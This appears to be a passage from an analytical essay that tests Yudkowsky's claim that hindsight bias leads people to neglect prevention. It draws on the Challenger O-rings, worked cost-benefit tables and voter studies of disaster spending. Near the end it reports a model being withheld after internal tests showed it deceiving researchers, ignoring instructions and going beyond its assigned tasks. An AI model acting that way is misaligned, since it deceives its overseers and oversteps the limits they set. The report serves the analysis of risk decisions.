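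The shuttle had other hazards. NASA kept lists of critical items for the main engines, the external tank, the boosters and the orbiter. After the Challenger accident, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report recommended re-evaluating every item in the two most serious categories. It also listed new concerns, such as a valve on the external tank that could register as closed when it was slightly open. The Commission wrote a separate chapter on safety problems that had played no part in the accident.

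However, the length of the critical items lists is a poor measure of how many warnings were as serious as the one about the O-rings. NASA assigned Criticality 1 by what would happen if a part failed, regardless of how likely it was to fail, so a strong part with a perfect record could be in the same category as a joint that kept showing damage. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the number of parts that could destroy the shuttle and were also showing signs of trouble, which must be smaller than the number of Criticality 1 items.

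The O-rings had shown such signs. According to the Commission's table, engineers found evidence of heat or leaking gas in the field joints, the type that failed on Challenger, after seven of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters they recovered. The seven included all four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F, but only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven would be about 1 in 250. Challenger's joints were at 31°F, 22 degrees below the 53°F of the coldest of those flights.

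Temperature is easier to pick out from the table after the accident than before it. The Commission also recorded the pressure that technicians used to check the joints for leaks, and argued that raising it had made damage more common. But according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, engineers at Thiokol warned officials the night before the launch that the cold could stiffen the O-rings and cause a disaster. Thiokol executives and NASA project managers rejected their calls for a delay.

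This counts against Yudkowsky's use of the example. By that night, NASA could have saved the crew without redesigning every suspect part. It could have followed a narrower general policy, such as postponing a launch whenever the engineers responsible for a part advise against it. Delays are expensive too, and the cost of this policy would depend on how often engineers wrongly gave such advice. Still, a formal objection to a particular launch is much stronger evidence of danger than an entry on a list.

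The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers another explanation of why the warning had lost its force, which she calls the "normalization of deviance". As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarizes her account, people at NASA gradually came to regard anomalies as normal, including the behavior of O-rings in the cold. The Commission similarly reported that as damage to the O-rings continued, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable. If these accounts are right, the O-ring problem looked like many others partly because managers had grown used to it. An organization can therefore change how severe a warning appears by the way it treats earlier ones, whereas Yudkowsky takes that apparent severity as given.

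A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post asked whether Richard Feynman, the physicist who served on the Commission, had fallen for hindsight bias in his criticism of NASA. Yudkowsky thought he had not, because Feynman had tried to describe a general policy that would catch all problems of the same severity, rather than simply asking why nobody fixed the O-rings. So Yudkowsky accepts that an inquiry can fairly criticize an organization after a disaster, provided it judges the general policy.

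### Fifty warnings

The number of comparable warnings is just as uncertain for September 11. Yudkowsky asked about fifty other worries in the comments on his 2007 post and wrote of "a thousand other warnings" in the chapter, but neither figure comes from a count. One reader pointed out that nobody would have had credible evidence for one of his examples, an invasion from Mars, and that the FBI ought to follow up the others anyway. A long list of warnings makes prevention expensive only if they are about equally credible.

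Suppose an agency has fifty problems, each with a 2% chance of leading to a $3 billion disaster, and each would cost $10 million to fix. Hindsight makes prevention look much cheaper than it would have been, because critics see one $10 million fix, while a policy of fixing all fifty problems would have cost $500 million.

The policy is still a good one, though. Each fix saves 2% of $3 billion on average, or $60 million, which is six times its cost. Whether it stays worthwhile depends on the size of the disaster and on how likely people think each warning is to be real:

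| Chance that a warning is real | Loss from a disaster | Average saving per fix | Cost per fix | Worth fixing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3 billion | $60 million | $10 million | Yes |
| 0.1% | $3 billion | $3 million | $10 million | No |
| 2% | $300 million | $6 million | $10 million | No |

In the last row, the agency would spend $500 million to save an average of $300 million, so it is right not to act on the warnings. If a disaster then happens, critics will make the mistake Yudkowsky describes, comparing a $10 million fix with a $300 million loss and calling the agency negligent. But if engineers could tell beforehand that all the danger lay in five of the fifty warnings, each of those five would have a 20% chance of being real. Fixing them would cost $50 million and save an average of $300 million, and the critics would have a point. The Thiokol engineers provided this kind of information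 when they objected to the launch.

The second row shows how prevention could be undervalued. It describes someone who believes that real dangers look obvious in advance, as past ones now seem to have. None of the fifty warnings looks obvious, so this person gives each a 0.1% chance and rejects a policy that is well worth its cost. Their only mistake is the probability, since they know exactly what each fix costs. Neither Fischhoff nor Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether people who see a past disaster as obvious then give unclear warnings too low a probability.

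## From past disasters to events without precedent

The last two steps of the extended argument are that people expect clear warning of the next danger, and that they therefore spend too little on preventing a catastrophe without precedent. The main difficulty with this argument is that hindsight bias can also lead people to take more precautions.

### Fear of blame

Anyone who expects to face jurors as harsh as those in the flood trial has a reason to take extra care. Kamin and Rachlinski predicted that potential defendants would spend more on safety than the benefits justify. Legal theorists had assumed that juries' mistakes about risk are random and so would roughly cancel out, but they would not if juries consistently lean toward finding negligence.

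Kamin and Rachlinski measured verdicts, not spending, so this remains a prediction. The prediction fails in their example if the city cares only about money. If the yearly chance of a flood is 9%, about the average estimate at the hearing, the city can expect to pay $90,000 a year (9% of $1,000,000), even if every jury would hold it liable. This is less than the $100,000 an operator costs.

The city would overspend if blame brought losses beyond the damages, such as lawyers' fees or a lost election, or if a partial precaution gave it full protection in court. For example, a $60,000 inspection that cuts the chance of a flood from 9% to 5% might prevent $40,000 of damage on average. The inspection isn't worth its price, but it saves the city $90,000 if juries then always clear the city. Both conditions seem common enough to make the prediction plausible for ordinary accidents.

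Fear of blame is a much weaker incentive when the catastrophe has no precedent. People learn to fear lawsuits and inquiries by watching others face them after accidents, and no one has faced them over a disaster that has never happened. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to sue or hold an inquiry. Even when there are survivors, a defendant can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million a year, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention.

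Hindsight bias may even count against precaution when nothing happens. After Nixon's diplomatic trips, subjects in Fischhoff and Beyth's study remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had not occurred. Someone who pays for protection against a disaster that never comes might likewise decide that it was never likely and the money was wasted. Most years pass without a catastrophe, so an official who worries about being judged in hindsight may be more afraid of looking alarmist than negligent. But predicting diplomatic events is very different from setting safety budgets, and the effect on budgets could be small.

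### Expecting a clear warning

For hindsight bias to reduce spending on new dangers, it has to change what people conclude when they see no clear warning. Some invented numbers show how that could work. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening, and clear warnings are never false alarms. If 90% of such disasters give a clear warning, its absence is very reassuring, and the chance falls to about 0.2%:

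(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98) ≈ 0.002

If only 20% of them give a clear warning, its absence means little, and the chance is still about 1.6%:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 0.016

Suppose 20% of disasters give clear warning, but people think 90% do because past disasters look obvious in hindsight. When these people see no warning, they will put the danger at about one-eighth of its true level, because they expect only 10% of disasters to come without warning when 80% do. This is the most plausible version of the argument's third step.

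Correcting hindsight bias could instead lead people to spend less on prevention. People who learn how ordinary the real warning looked also learn how many ordinary-looking warnings weren't followed by a disaster, which is a reason to take the next one less seriously.

An experiment could test this by having all participants read about the same past disaster and showing half of them all the other warnings that officials had on file at the time. All participants would then judge some unclear warnings of a new, unrelated danger. If hindsight bias makes people complacent, those who saw the whole file should give the new danger a higher probability than the others do and offer more to prevent it. Because both groups would have just read about a disaster, the difference could not be explained by how easily they recalled one.

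### Foresight bias and availability

Kamin and Rachlinski also suggested that people may underestimate the likelihood of events that have not happened yet, a foresight bias they summed up as "what has not happened will not happen". If they are right, the people at the hearing may have underestimated the risk, and the jurors may have been closer to the truth.

The experiment compared the two groups with each other, not with a correct answer, so it can't show which group was wrong. The bridge was new, so no flood of this kind had happened there, but the testimony allows a rough estimate of the risk. The river had been dangerously high in about 8% of the past sixty years, and a flood also required something to get stuck under the bridge. That suggests a yearly chance of 8% or less, so the hearing's average estimate of 9% does not look too low.

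Foresight bias is close to the 2008 chapter's point that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because no one has seen one. But foresight bias describes a pattern, while availability is a possible cause of it. They lead to different predictions about events that have never happened but are easy to picture, such as an alien invasion. Films about invasions should raise people's estimates of the risk if they judge by availability, but not if they simply assume that new things don't happen.

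Neither explanation requires anyone to have misjudged a past disaster. To distinguish them from hindsight bias, researchers could compare people who remember past disasters as surprising with people who remember them as obvious. If both groups neglect new dangers equally, hindsight bias is not the cause.

The availability explanation also implies that people who have lived through a disaster should want more prevention. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for natural disasters and providing relief afterward. People who had experienced a disaster in the past ten years gave no more to preparation than others did. The result was the same when Bechtel and Mannino measured exposure to disasters using local records of damage and injuries instead of respondents' own reports.

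Some participants read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated about $5 million more to preparation than a comparison group, which allocated about $44 million. People may therefore undervalue prevention partly because they don't know how well it works. The study is weaker evidence about unprecedented events, since even Americans who have never been in a hurricane have seen many on the news.

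Yudkowsky gives another possible cause elsewhere in the chapter. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Human extinction could likewise come from any of many causes, including some that no one has thought of.

Specific details can lead people to pay more for less protection. In one study, business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, another offered $13.90 for both flights, and a third offered $7.44 for the entire trip, including both flights. If people think about catastrophes in the same way, they will pay too little for general protection but may pay too much to prevent a particular disaster they can picture.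 They would then undervalue the prevention of only some unprecedented catastrophes.

### Whether voters reward prevention

Taleb's claim that prevention is thankless does not depend on hindsight bias either. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested a similar claim using results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They checked whether the president's party gained votes in a county after federal disaster spending there rose. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, the national swing in each election, recent disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county.

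Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person won about 0.8 percentage points more of a county's vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief. In line with these incentives, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

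Healy and Malhotra also found that 1% more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was associated with about 0.1% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending corresponded to about $49 million less damage, or roughly $7 saved per dollar in a single cycle. Including later cycles, and allowing for interest and depreciation, they estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar.

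The $15 is an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project may be worth less if governments fund the most urgent ones first. The standard error they report for the effect on damage also implies a wide range, roughly $3 to $27, though even the low end would make preparedness a good investment.

Voters may have been rewarding politicians who sent them money rather than showing indifference to prevention itself. Healy and Malhotra found that only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for farmers who had lost crops, won votes. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Preparedness spending is also nearly all for shared benefits, with only 0.4% going to individuals.

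In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that the public does want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the reverse. Participants also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating about three times as much as spending more on relief. Gilens and colleagues think voters may fail to reward prevention in real elections because they never hear about it, while relief follows a disaster that is already in the news.

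The survey described prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which makes it sound as if the disaster is coming and the spending will work, whereas real voters have to decide whether to believe either. To check that people act on their answers, Gilens and colleagues looked at state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on the ballot. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all state referendums put on the ballot by legislatures, but only 11 were about disaster prevention, so the difference means little.

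They found a statewide poll for only one ballot measure, a 2006 California plan to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. About 60% of those with an opinion supported it in the poll, and 64% voted for it. Healy and Malhotra discuss the same vote as an exception. Experts had called the state's flood danger a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Katrina, which supporters cited in their ballot argument. So the best evidence that people vote for prevention when they say they will comes from a vote held soon after a famous flood.

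Politicians may also misread what voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically prioritize relief because they think the public cares more about it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short said that voters are unlikely to punish spending on prevention if it isn't wasteful, has bipartisan support, and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. The last condition is harder to meet for a catastrophe that has never happened, because officials have no earlier losses to point to.

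Voters could also have good reasons to distrust prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model of fully rational voters who know that politicians spend too little on prevention, yet would punish anyone who spent more because they can't see politicians' motives. A corrupt politician might build an unnecessary dam to profit from the contract, and voters who don't know how likely a flood is can't tell this dam from a necessary one.

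Suppose, using invented numbers, that one politician in five is corrupt and always builds the dam, while honest politicians build it only when the danger is real, which is 10% of the time. Then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%, of the politicians who build dams are corrupt. Voters are right to be suspicious, and an honest politician who wants to be reelected may not build a dam even when it is needed. The problem is likely to be worse for unprecedented dangers, because voters have even less idea whether the danger is real.

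Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, found that doubts about results matter as well. He asked people in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, to choose between hypothetical candidates for parliament after a flood. They favored candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. When they learned that the preparedness work had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. He found no evidence that worries about corruption explained the difference, which weighs against applying Gailmard and Patty's model there.

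All these studies concern familiar hazards, and none measured hindsight bias. They suggest people will support prevention when they can see that it works. In Malawi, no one could see that it worked until a flood happened. A society can't learn in the same way whether it has prevented its own extinction.

### Warnings about AI

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) applies hindsight bias to AI. He argues against waiting for a clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) is close before working on its dangers. He writes that "in hindsight we know what we ought to notice", whereas people at the time don't know which signs matter. In 1901, for example, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky thinks that people who expect to see such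 developments coming have learned the wrong lesson from history books, which set out the signs in order.

This is closer to the third step of the argument than anything in the 2008 chapter. But the evidence for it is a handful of anecdotes, which he chose knowing how they turned out. Experts have also predicted breakthroughs that took much longer than they expected.

Yudkowsky argues that people fail to act mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm helps by making it acceptable to leave. If he is right, people could judge the danger from AI correctly and still do nothing, and curing them of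 hindsight bias would not help.

Some precautions against AI already require visible sacrifices. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But in internal tests it had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

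Customers can see what they would have gained from the model, but no one will find out what harm it would have done, so Taleb expects this kind of decision to go unthanked. OpenAI made it anyway, without a past disaster to justify it. The company did have direct evidence of misbehavior by the model it was about to release, which is often missing for unprecedented dangers.

OpenAI still had to judge that evidence without knowing the outcome. The test results will probably look like an obvious warning if a later model causes a catastrophe, but they may look like minor faults in a new technology if none does. As with the O-rings, anyone weighing the results beforehand has to ask how many others look equally serious and what would have to be given up to act on all of them.
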